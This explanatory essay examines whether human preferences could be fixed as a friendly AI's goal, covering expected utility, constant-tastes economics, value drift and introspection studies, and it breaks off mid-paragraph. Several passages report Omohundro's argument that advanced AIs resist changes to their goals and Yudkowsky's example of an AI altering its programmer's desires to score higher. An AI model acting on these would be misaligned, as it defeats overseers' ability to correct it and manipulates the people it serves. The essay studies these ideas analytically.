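# Can human preferences serve as a fixed goal system for a friendly AI?

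## The proposal to give an AI a fixed set of human preferences

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, possibly far more capable than any person, whose goals are good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, brought the term into use around 2001. Since then, a recurring proposal for building one has been to find out what people ultimately want and make that the AI's permanent goal. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) described this as programming an AI's goal system "to want what we want" before the AI improves itself beyond human control. They thought it might be the only lasting solution to the risk from AI, but very hard to achieve because human values are complex and difficult to specify.

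Muehlhauser and Helm use a thought experiment to explain why one might copy human preferences instead of writing down a moral code. An unstoppable genie announces that in fifty years it will collect a consistent set of moral principles and permanently enforce them throughout the universe. If the principles call for as much pleasure as possible, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving one pleasant experience for ever. A machine designed to minimise human suffering could do so by painlessly killing everyone. Hardly anyone wants either outcome, so people's preferences already rule both out without a moral theory.

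### Goals, utilities and an umbrella

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or option above another. A value is a lasting concern that explains many of a person's preferences. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the other terms.

A woman about to take a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She likes best to be dry with her hands free, next best to be dry and carrying the umbrella, and least to be wet. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes; say hers gives 10, 5 and 0. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act:

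EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She takes it.

Dryness and free hands are her terminal values, meaning that she values them for their own sake. The umbrella has only instrumental value, as a means to staying dry. Her goal system is the part of her that determines which outcomes she tries to bring about. If the forecast improves and the chance of rain drops to 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home scores 9 against 5 for carrying it, so she no longer wants to carry it. Her goal system is still the same, because only her belief about the chance of rain has changed.

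In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called terminal goals "supergoals" and the steps towards them "subgoals", and observed that subgoals can "twinkle and shift as easily as reality itself" while the supergoals stay constant. This is a large part of why a fixed target looks possible, since much apparent change in what people want could be change in their beliefs about how to achieve their supergoals. But Yudkowsky did not think that humans have a clearly defined set of supergoals. He wrote that a person's supergoals might be the philosophical aims she declares, her emotions, or pain and pleasure, depending on how one looks at her.

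The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. Suppose a second walker assigns utilities of 8, 4 and 2 to the same three outcomes, and the chance of rain is still 0.6. She ranks the outcomes as the first walker does, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. A machine that learned only the order of people's preferences could therefore make the wrong choice for them whenever the outcome was uncertain.

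### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes

It is fair to ask where such numbers come from, since nobody finds a 5 in her head next to the thought of an umbrella. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. Their major contribution, according to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, was the attempt to derive the expected-utility rule from axioms about preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a page on a discussion site that will come up again, lists four axioms. For any lotteries A, B and C:

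- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides leaves her ranking alone. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

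If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, then a utility function exists such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. Continuity lets us measure an outcome's utility by finding a lottery the agent considers equally good. The first walker's 5 means that she considers a dry walk with the umbrella as good as an even chance between her best outcome and getting wet. The second walker would accept a one-in-three chance of her best outcome because getting wet bothers her less.

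The axioms have a practical defence. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked his audience to imagine someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person can drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up anywhere he likes better than where he started. Other agents can also exploit him by selling him each leg of the trip. Real people do break the axioms, however, and Muehlhauser and Helm cite experimental evidence of this going back to the 1950s. The theorem provides no utility function to copy for a person with incoherent preferences.

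Perfectly coherent preferences would still give the fixed-goal proposal only limited support, because all the axioms concern a ranking that someone holds at one moment. On the standard picture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), beliefs and desires determine what an agent chooses "on any given occasion". The tutorial *Why you must maximize expected utility* likewise treats a single choice at a single time before it turns to repeated ones. Suppose the walker hates rain at thirty and loves it at sixty. She can satisfy every axiom at both ages with two different utility functions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Writing dates into the outcomes ("rain on my sixtieth birthday") does not help, since the function then records what the thirty-year-old thinks about that birthday. The theorem concerns only coherence, so whether people's preferences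 stay constant has to be settled by evidence about people.

In an article from the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala pointed out another limit, which is that utility functions describe behaviour but not its causes. A model may record that passengers prefer to save money but not why, so it will fail to predict when another concern overrides that preference. This matters a lot for a machine that is supposed to act well in situations nobody has faced before.

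### Why designers wanted the goal to be fixed

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will protect its utility function from modification. This argument is the main reason to doubt that an AI could be given a rough goal and corrected later. Such a system chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results with its current utility function. Changing its own goals is one of the actions it can consider, and an unusually important one, because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A later version with different goals would work towards different results, which would nearly always score worse by the current function, so the system has reason to prevent the change.

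*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants only to win games of chess. If someone tries to make it value checkers too, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. A wish to win at chess and an ability to plan are enough to make it resist, without fear, pride or a special instinct for self-preservation.

Omohundro allowed exceptions, and they help to show what the argument covers. In the talk he gave three, all of which arise because the function is a physical thing stored inside the machine:

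- A peculiar function might reward the machine for overwriting that very function.
- A machine short of memory might delete parts of its function that it expects never to use.
- A machine in conflict with another might give itself a taste for costly revenge and reveal this, so as to deter attack.

By 2013 he had added cases in which an AI bargains. An AI that had become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and one that had been defeated might accept altered goals that keep some of its original aims if it would otherwise be destroyed. In these cases, as in the revenge case, the AI gives up some of its goals because doing so serves its current goals, so the goals it starts with still govern the outcome.

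This argument is about an idealised agent, so its strength depends on how closely a real machine resembles one. Muehlhauser and Helm used "goal system" to mean a future design with a utility function over states of the world. They explicitly excluded the reinforcement learners of their day, which aim only to collect as much reward as possible. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, which leaves designers some room to do so.

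If the argument holds, a machine with a bad goal would defend it against its makers, and a machine with a good goal would keep it through every round of self-improvement, long after people had lost the ability to check. Designers therefore have reason to install the right goal first, since it may last. But a machine with a motive to preserve its goal could still fail to do so. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system" among the technical problems still to solve. He considered this relatively straightforward in theory, and thought the hard part was designing an invariant that would not wipe out the human species.

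### From 2001 to the present

*Creating Friendly AI*, the earliest full treatment, left more room for revision than the phrase "fixed goal" suggests. Yudkowsky defined friendliness as actions that benefit people and do not harm them, taken by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. He ruled out solutions that would work only while the AI was unintelligent or misinformed. He also separated three tasks: getting a particular decision right, building an AI that can learn to get such decisions right, and building one that wants to learn. He expected programmers to make mistakes about particular decisions and put most of his effort into an architecture that could recover from them. He thought a perfect friendly AI would even redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy than his.

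By 2004 Yudkowsky had a more definite target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He accepted that this could change as people grew up and made further decisions. A designer might therefore try to hold constant either the content of people's preferences or the method a machine uses to work them out. Later writers often conflate the two.

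Much of that argument took place between 2008 and 2012 on Less Wrong and the blog that preceded it. In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky responded to objections he expected from readers. One was that a superintelligence with a worthless goal would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. Omohundro's argument applies here, because the machine has only its current utility function to judge by. In 2010, Phil Goetz criticised the project on different grounds. His post "Only humans can have human values" argued that human values have no definite content apart from the brains and surroundings of the people who hold them. Two years later, after surveying the psychology of motivation and moral judgement, Muehlhauser and Helm still recommended building on preferences, as long as they were idealised.

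Machine-learning practitioners arrived at a similar approach for different reasons. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found that existing alignment techniques represent human preferences with a single, static reward function, the formal score that training pushes a system to maximise. They describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. A static function has to favour either her earlier or her later preference. Engineers can use one for convenience, without believing in an unchanging human core, but the effect on Alice is much the same as if they did believe in one.

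### The four claims

In its plainest form, where the content of the goal never changes, the proposal needs all of the following to be true.

- A core exists. Beneath their passing wants people have some set of terminal values, and the wants depend on it.
- The core is stable. It stays the same over a life, or over generations if the target is humanity as a whole.
- Someone can read it, whether through introspection, questioning, observation of choices or some other form of elicitation, which is the general name for procedures that find out preferences.
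- It keeps its meaning in a machine. When a powerful optimiser pursues the core as written down, the results are still ones that people recognise as what they wanted.

Any of these can fail on its own. The walker who hates rain at thirty and loves it at sixty has a clear core at each age, but it is not stable. Another person might have a core that never changes but be unable to report it, and her choices might fit several accounts of what it is. Even a correct reading of the core can go wrong when it is transferred to an AI. People like to see one another smile, but in one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

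The fixed-core view is that beneath changing wants, each person, or humanity as a whole, has preferences that do not change and that designers could give to an AI. The proposal's other claims depend on this core existing, and doubts about that are older than the proposal. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous" and warned against picturing ourselves as having well-defined wishes that we merely struggle to express.

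## Arguments that a fixed core lies beneath changing wants

People's wants change all the time, so anyone who holds the fixed-core view has to explain how the core stays the same. One explanation, from economics, is that prices, skills and circumstances cause the changes. Two others come from the discussion of friendly AI. In one, a person's values are more like a question she keeps asking than the answers she gives at any one time. In the other, they are the standard by which she judges changes in what she wants.

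### Constant tastes and growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should try to explain human behaviour without ever supposing that tastes have changed. The title is an old Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. On their reading, people do not argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

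Households in their model do not get utility directly from what they buy. They combine purchases with their own time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker called commodities, written Z, and a constant utility function ranks only these:

U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ)

A household uses a concert ticket, a free evening and a trained ear to produce enjoyment of music, and it values the enjoyment itself. Each commodity produced this way has a shadow price, the cost to the household of producing one more unit. This price depends on the household's skills and the value of its time as well as on shop prices, so demand for tickets can change a lot while the utility function stays the same.

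Their main example answers the economist Alfred Marshall, who had written that hearing good music tends to strengthen a man's taste for it. Stigler and Becker described the same listener with two equations:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

M is the amount of musical appreciation, Z is now everything else the listener enjoys, t is the time spent on music, and S is the listener's skill. An hour of music yields more appreciation when S is higher, and S grows with past appreciation and education. Listening therefore reduces the time needed for later appreciation, and people consume more of a thing when it takes less time to get.

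For example, suppose a woman has ten hours to divide between music and everything else, and her utility function is √M + √Z. An hour of music yields S units of appreciation, M, and an hour of other activities always yields one unit of Z. As a beginner she has S = 1, and she does best by giving five hours to each. Years later she has S = 4, so a unit of appreciation takes her only a quarter of an hour, and she does best with eight hours of music and two of everything else. She listens to more music, but her utility function has not changed.

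Listening time does not have to rise. If her utility function were −1/M − 1/Z, the same gain in skill would cut her listening from five hours to three hours and twenty minutes, though her appreciation would rise from 5 units to about 13. Stigler and Becker found that, in general, time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price.

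Their full model also counts music as an investment, because an hour of it today saves time later. The price of appreciation at age j is

πⱼ = w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ

where w is the value of an hour, MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that one more hour yields at that age, and Aⱼ is the value of the future time saved. Aⱼ falls towards zero as the end of life approaches, because there are fewer years left in which to use the skill. Stigler and Becker concluded that the habit of music may look stronger in the young than in the old.

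For heroin the signs reverse. The commodity is euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so A has a plus sign in the price formula. Euphoria becomes more expensive and the user gets less of it. But if her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning she gives up little of it when its price rises, she will take more and more heroin to produce what she still wants. Her use grows with exposure while her tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes the addiction, whereas most people would suppose that the addiction causes the inelastic demand.

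They explained advertising, custom and fashion in a similar way. An advertisement leads people to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already want. Young people take up new customs faster than their elders because they have more years to benefit from the new skills. People buy fashionable clothes for social distinction, which they want just as much when the fashion changes.

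Yudkowsky's distinction between supergoals and subgoals explained changes in wants by changes in belief. The fixed-core view now gains a second explanation, which is that a person can come to want different things because she has become better or worse at enjoying them. A designer could hope to give an AI the constant function over appreciation, distinction and so on, and leave it to work out what each person should buy or do at each age.

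### Whether any behaviour could count against constant tastes

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They wanted economists to choose between assuming constant tastes and assuming changing ones by asking which assumption produced more useful analysis. They called their hypothesis trivial because it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible.

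They did name something that might contradict it, which is behaviour that stays the same while prices and incomes change. But they went on to explain such behaviour too. Looking for the best price takes effort, so a sensible shopper searches once and then keeps going back to the same seller for a while. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the result of a search gets worse at a rate δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is

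r = √(2C / δp)

If searching for a better price costs $10, and a $5 item's price changes by about 1% between purchases, a buyer with constant tastes should search only once every 20 purchases. Ignoring price changes between searches is therefore consistent with having constant tastes.

In the invented music example, the listener's utility from t hours of music is √(4t), or 2√t, when her skill S is 4. An observer who sees her listening rise from five hours to eight can say that her skill quadrupled while her tastes stayed constant. He can also say that her skill never changed and that she now cares twice as much about music. Both explanations give the same formula, so no record of her hours could distinguish them. If an observer can choose the history of an unmeasured skill after seeing the behaviour, he can make constant tastes fit almost anything.

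In a short article also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Callahan (2001) objected that this view rules out changes of taste by definition. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed.

Stigler and Becker had a partial answer, because evidence can count against particular versions of their theory. An economist can estimate how elastic the demand for a commodity is by observing how people respond when the things needed to produce it become more expensive. High elasticity suggests a beneficial addiction such as music, and low elasticity suggests a harmful one. If a cigarette tax made heavy smokers cut down sharply, that would count against treating smoking as harmful in their sense, but the economist could reclassify smoking and still assume that tastes are constant.

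They also thought that changes in taste made for worse explanations, because a change of taste can explain any behaviour, with "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on price are limited by the law that people buy less of something when its price rises. This is a good reason for an economist to look for a hidden price before attributing behaviour to a change of taste, but a much weaker reason for a designer to believe that a constant function exists and can be copied, because an assumption can be useful in research without being true of anyone.

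The difference would matter a great deal to an AI trying to help the heroin user. Stigler and Becker held that, if she foresaw the consequences accurately, she is better off than if someone stopped her. On their account, an AI should look for ways to give her euphoria with fewer bad consequences later (they tentatively suggested methadone). If heroin has changed her tastes, the AI has to choose between what she wanted before and what she wants now. Her behaviour could be the same whether or not her tastes have changed.

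Philosophers have since tried to work out which preference changes the constant-taste model can handle. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compared three models. In the first, a person's preferences change only because she gets new information. In the second, her prior beliefs can also change, and in the third, so can her fundamental desires. The fixed-core view is compatible with the first two models but not the third.

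In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) argued that the standard model is elegant but fails when experiences or psychological changes alter a person's preferences without teaching her anything. They treat each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect her preferences at a given time. When different dimensions start to matter, her preferences change. A new parent who suddenly minds the traffic on her street might be an example, since she already knew about the traffic.

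A defender of the core could reply that the rule linking these dimensions to preferences is constant. That may be true, but the core would then be a rule that ranks options differently in different psychological states, so a designer would still have to decide which state the AI should go by.

### An AI that changes its programmer

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, started from the machine. He imagined a programmer who gives an AI the principle "Do what I want" and avoids all the cruder mistakes, so that the AI really does score the world by whether the programmer's desires are satisfied. X and Y are two kinds of thing that he might want:

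| What the programmer desires | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

At first, the programmer weakly desires X, which is hard to obtain. If the AI leaves him as he is and supplies 20 units of X, it scores 20. If it alters him to strongly desire Y, which is easy to make, and then makes 30 units of Y, it scores 60. Yudkowsky suggested that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable, in which case the AI would turn the world into iron and the altered programmer would be delighted.

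This is an early, informal example of an influence incentive, where an AI scores higher by changing the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Yudkowsky thought designers could not patch the problem. If they capped the utility, or told the AI to ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, it would still do best by making him want something it could supply with near certainty. A ban on modifying him would stop the AI from talking to him, because talking to people changes them. A ban on particular kinds of modification would give a superintelligent AI a reason to search for kinds the designers had forgotten.

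He explained what had gone wrong by comparing two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on the first, it computes 2 + 3 and shows 5. The second computes what it will itself show when someone presses those keys, so any answer it shows, whether 5 or 5,000, is correct. An AI told to bring about whatever the programmer wants is like the second calculator, because it can make any outcome count as success by changing the programmer.

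Yudkowsky argued that people are like the first calculator. When someone wonders what she ought to do, she is asking how to keep her friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and around a thousand other things, not what she will decide to do. She can discover that she answered badly, which would be impossible if her decision made the answer right. So for Yudkowsky, the question or the framework behind it is fixed, and a moral argument can change even her terminal values.

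He added that the designer's job is harder because the first calculator cannot read its own circuits and so cannot print out the question it has been computing. People are in the same position, so they would need an AI to find the question in their brains and answer it, without simply treating whatever they say as the answer.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had given up on patches too quickly. One suggested letting the AI give people more of what they want without changing their wants. Much later, another proposed defining human values by facts from before the AI began to run, so that no later change to the programmer could affect the score. This seems to remove the AI's reason to alter the programmer. It also fixes the target at a particular moment, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's conclusion than the reader who proposed it seems to have thought.

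A different reader doubted the claim about people. Ascetics study philosophies that teach them to want less, and plenty of people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Both seem to be making their own desires easier to satisfy. Someone answered that these people change only their instrumental values, not their terminal ones, but conceded that this would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to test. As with the listener's unmeasured skill, one can always describe the change in a way that leaves the core unchanged.

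### Where the fixed question comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord prompted Yudkowsky's essay *Morality as Fixed Computation* by trying to summarise Yudkowsky's view as "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary, and Ord replied in the comments. He wrote Q_P for the fixed question belonging to a person P, so that P ought to do X when X answers Q_P. He asked what generates Q_P and whether it must be tied to a particular time. If P's preferences change, either she meant different things by "should" before and after the change, or she meant the same thing and was wrong at one of those times. Ord asked which was true, and whether it mattered if the change came from better information.

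Yudkowsky replied that evolution and cultural history cause a person to have her particular question, Q_P, and that an AI would learn it by examining her brain. She could justify it only by appealing to the question itself. He described Q_P as "an initial state that includes the specification of how it changes". One could work out from that state how her values would change, which is the idea behind idealised preferences.

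Ord tested this with an imaginary woman called Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether Mary means her own pleasure or everyone's when she asks what she should do. Yudkowsky answered that her question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments. On his view, Mary's "should" refers to what she would value after hearing them.

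Ord also described a chain of changes. At time T1 a person approves of the values she will have at T2, and at T2 she approves of those she will have at T3, but at T1 she would have disapproved of the values at T3. The example raises the question of whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Yudkowsky called this progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. His answer is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. If later values can be legitimate even though the person would have condemned them at the start, then her starting point fixes how her values may change but not where they end up. Yudkowsky also allowed that people who heard the same arguments in different orders might settle on different values, in which case even the rule for change would not determine a single result.

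The outcome then depends on which changes the rule permits. Another reader, Tom McCabe, imagined that someone had reprogrammed all of humanity, including the victims, to like murder, and asked whether the AI should follow people's earlier preferences or their present ones. One respondent wanted everyone changed back and refused to take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe asked whether a person born in 1800 and brought to the present should have refused, on the same grounds, to listen to arguments against slavery.

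Yudkowsky's test was whether a change came about in a way that was acceptable under the person's earlier values. Learning a fact passes this test, but being drugged or reprogrammed does not. When a commenter pointed out that he would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only new facts, he agreed that he would not trust some AIs to tell him true things. He also said that his preference for facts over drugs was his own moral judgement. So the answer to Ord is that the fixed question is tied to a particular time, and someone has to make a value judgement about which later changes are faithful to it.

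### Preference as the standard for judging change

In *Value deathism*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) replied to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson, who were both fairly relaxed about values changing. Goertzel expected human values to go on evolving alongside AI. Hanson thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. Nesov compared them to people who persuade themselves that death is desirable because it seems unavoidable. He wrote that value drift would not be all right even if it were impossible to prevent.

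The reasoning is Omohundro's argument about goal preservation, applied to humanity. Descendants with different values may be delighted with the future they make, but Nesov's readers can judge it only by their present values. The argument concerns the final outcome, so it applies whether values drift suddenly or over a thousand years.

A commenter supported him by arguing that hardly anyone would accept $1,000 now if it meant their relatives would be tortured one minute after their own death. People's preferences cover a future they will not be there to see, and nobody thinks the torture stops mattering because the person who objects to it has died.

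In an exchange on Less Wrong, Nesov defined preference as what a person would want on reflection, given unlimited computing power, as distinct from her actual wants, likes or actions. She may well be mistaken about it. He compared it to what a computer program does, which its code completely determines even if nobody could work it out from the code in finite time. Another user, rwallace, objected that people constantly violate the axioms of decision theory, change their preferences in response to experience, argument and social pressure, and even seek out experiences that will change them. Nesov accepted that people do all this and asked whether it was good that they did. He thought any answer would itself be a judgement of preference, so such changes could not show that no preference lay behind them.

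The exchange then showed how hard it is to get outside Nesov's definition, which counts any exception a person states as part of that person's preference. Rwallace denied wanting to be consistent in Nesov's sense. Nesov replied that whatever rwallace did want amounted to a consistent statement about all of time. As a counterexample, rwallace said that he would rather people did not die, but he would not force anyone who had chosen to die to stay alive. Nesov said that an AI could handle that condition too.

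The same reply applies to a commenter on *Value deathism* who said that his present values include a wish for future events to update them. If so, updating them accords with his present standard, and Nesov need not count it as drift. Another commenter said that our ancestors disapproved of lending at interest but would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work today. A defender can again say that the ancestors lacked only information.

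Someone in the same discussion raised a more awkward case, puberty. A child comes to value sex without having learned a fact that makes it worth valuing. Adults rarely wish this hadn't happened, though many would have found the prospect disgusting at eight. Whether the change was good depends on whether it is judged by the child's wants or the adult's. Nesov would presumably ask what the child would have wanted on full reflection, but nobody knows how to find that out without first deciding whether the child who does the reflecting has grown up.

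In *What does it mean to optimize future?*, the user red75 questioned whether making the future go well has to mean maximising a fixed function known in advance. A person might also care about how values develop, not only about how the result scores on today's function. Red75 suspected that Nesov had misread his own values, but acknowledged that he might really value what he said he did.

Another complaint is that the argument proves too much. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* makes this complaint about similar arguments, which warn that future AIs will want things we cannot predict and would not value. Those arguments apply just as well to human descendants who change. So does the one in *Value deathism*, since it has no special premise about machines. Nesov had already accepted this consequence when he refused to treat gradual change as business as usual. Readers who find it absurd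 to regret that their great-grandchildren will hold different opinions will take it as a reason to reject one of his premises.

### A believer who loses her religion

Another participant in the exchange, whpearson, doubted that anyone could have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology, meaning a settled view of what kinds of things exist. Whpearson asked whether a religious person with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of reviving it later, and said that if not, a fixed preference sounded like a bad thing to have.

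Suppose the believer most wants her soul to be saved. Her utility function assigns a high number to outcomes in which it is saved and a low number to the rest. A better weather forecast changed only the probabilities of outcomes the walker had already ranked. But when the believer concludes that there are no souls, she discovers that none of the outcomes she ranked can happen as she described them. Her function either ranks all the remaining outcomes equally or doesn't rank them at all.

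One can reply that she cared about her soul only because she wanted to go on existing, and that she had a false belief about how to do so. In that case, cryonics is a new means to an old end and her core is unchanged. But she might equally have wanted to be close to God, or to be the kind of person who deserves salvation, and then cryonics would not help. While she believed, all these wishes called for the same actions, so she never had to rank them. She may have had a ranking all along without knowing it, or she may make one up after she loses her faith.

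Nesov proposed a definition of shared preference that did not mention souls or any other contents of the world. Two agents have the same preference, he said, if they agree on what should be done or thought in every possible state of mind. Whpearson objected that this would make everybody's preferences identical, because he too would want paperclips if he were put in the state of mind of a machine that wants only paperclips. Nesov answered that agents should be compared by how each judges the other's situation. The machine thinks it should be making paperclips and Whpearson, as he is now, does not, so their preferences differ.

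The correction fixes the definition, but the definition is still hard to apply to the former believer. Her preference has survived only if, before and after losing her faith, she would have given the same verdicts about what to do in each state of mind, including unbelief. As a believer, she might have said that a woman who had lost her faith should pray until it returned, but as an unbeliever she thinks the woman should get on with her life. If those are her considered verdicts, her preference has changed by Nesov's test. If they are not, someone has to work out what she would have said after unlimited reflection, and Nesov expected such comparisons to be uncomputable in general. He could name easy cases, such as two exact copies of one program, but they don't include a person before and after a conversion.

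### Fixed by definition, or stable in people

The walker now loves the rain she used to hate, but nothing she does at sixty can change the utility function she had at thirty, just as growing taller does not change her height at ten. In this sense her standard is fixed, and so is everyone else's.

Yudkowsky's fixed question and Nesov's preference are fixed in the way that a person's height at age ten is fixed. But giving an AI a permanent goal requires something in people that lasts, and Nesov did not assume that it exists. In his exchange with rwallace, he treated uncontrolled drift of preference as a danger facing humanity and wanted a friendly AI partly to stop it, so he must have thought that human preference could drift.

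Only evidence can show that people have a stable standard. Such evidence would include a single utility function that predicts a person's choices decades apart, with her skills and beliefs measured separately so that changes in them couldn't be used to explain away every failed prediction. It would also help to know whether people who meet the same arguments in a different order end up with similar values, and whether believers who lose their faith tend to replace it in similar ways. Without such evidence, a designer who installs today's standard is choosing which period's values to fix, and a designer in 1800 could have used the same definition to defend installing the standard of that time.

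## Extracting preferences from what people say and do

Even if people have a stable standard, someone has to find it and write it down as a utility function before a machine can use it. The obvious ways to find it are to ask people what they want and to watch what they choose. Asking can change a person's preferences, but we assume for now that it doesn't.

### What people report about their reasons

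The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one study, they set out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked customers which was best. The pairs were identical, but customers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

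Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by consulting a general theory of why someone would prefer one pair of stockings to another, such as the belief that people prefer a better knit. Their evidence included a study in which students read a job applicant's file. The researchers had varied several details in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students judged her and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much each detail would influence someone. The guesses closely matched the reports, but neither had much relation to the actual effects, except for judgements of the applicant's intelligence. If the students had been able to observe their own reasoning, their reports should have been more accurate than the guesses.

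People will explain choices they never made. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a 2005 experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked for their reasons. Few of the men noticed. The rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some praised the woman's smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

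In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect of the spilled coffee by comparing students who read about it with students who didn't. Each student saw only one version of the file and so couldn't make that comparison. Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was hard to refute, because they could say that anyone who gave an accurate report had relied on a general theory that happened to be right. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can often say accurately what they are attending to during a task, but may have to guess when asked afterwards why they did something.

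The customers' choices of stockings are also weak evidence about values, because the four pairs were identical, so something trivial had to decide between them.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

A better test uses options that differ in ways people care about. Suppose a woman is choosing between flats that differ in size and quietness. A researcher can assume that she adds up the advantages of each flat, giving each attribute a weight, and that her choices are a little random:

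P(she chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D = w₁ × (A's lead in size) + w₂ × (A's lead in quietness)

If A scores 2 points higher on size and 3 points lower on quietness, and her weights are 1 and 0.5, then D is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and she chooses A about 62% of the time. The researcher doesn't know her weights, so he estimates them by finding the weights that best predict many of her choices. He can then compare these fitted weights with the ones she reports.

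Adam Morris, Molly Crockett and colleagues recently made this comparison in people and found that reported weights tracked fitted weights well enough to challenge the view that people are mostly ignorant of how they choose. Their results are compatible with the stockings study, since someone can know that she cares a lot about quietness without knowing that seeing a flat last made her more likely to choose it.

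A woman might also give accurate weights by guessing, because she knows that most people like quiet flats. Guessing is hard to rule out in people, but *Self-Interpretability* (2025) ruled it out in a similar experiment on language models, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains. The experiment tested whether models could describe the weights behind their own choices between, for example, two condominiums. The researchers drew five weights at random for each of many imaginary agents and trained the models on a total of 5,000 example choices by these agents, without showing the models the weights. The weights that two models then reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that governed their choices. For untrained models, which could only guess, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

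Even so, the models may not have been observing their own decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that training could have stored a fact about their preferences, which they later looked up. A person might likewise know that she likes quiet flats the way she knows her address. This would not matter to a designer who only wants to know what she likes, as long as the stored fact is true.

The researcher also has to measure the same attribute that the person names. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe. The participants then held several conversations. Each began with up to four language models answering the same message, and the participants scored every answer.

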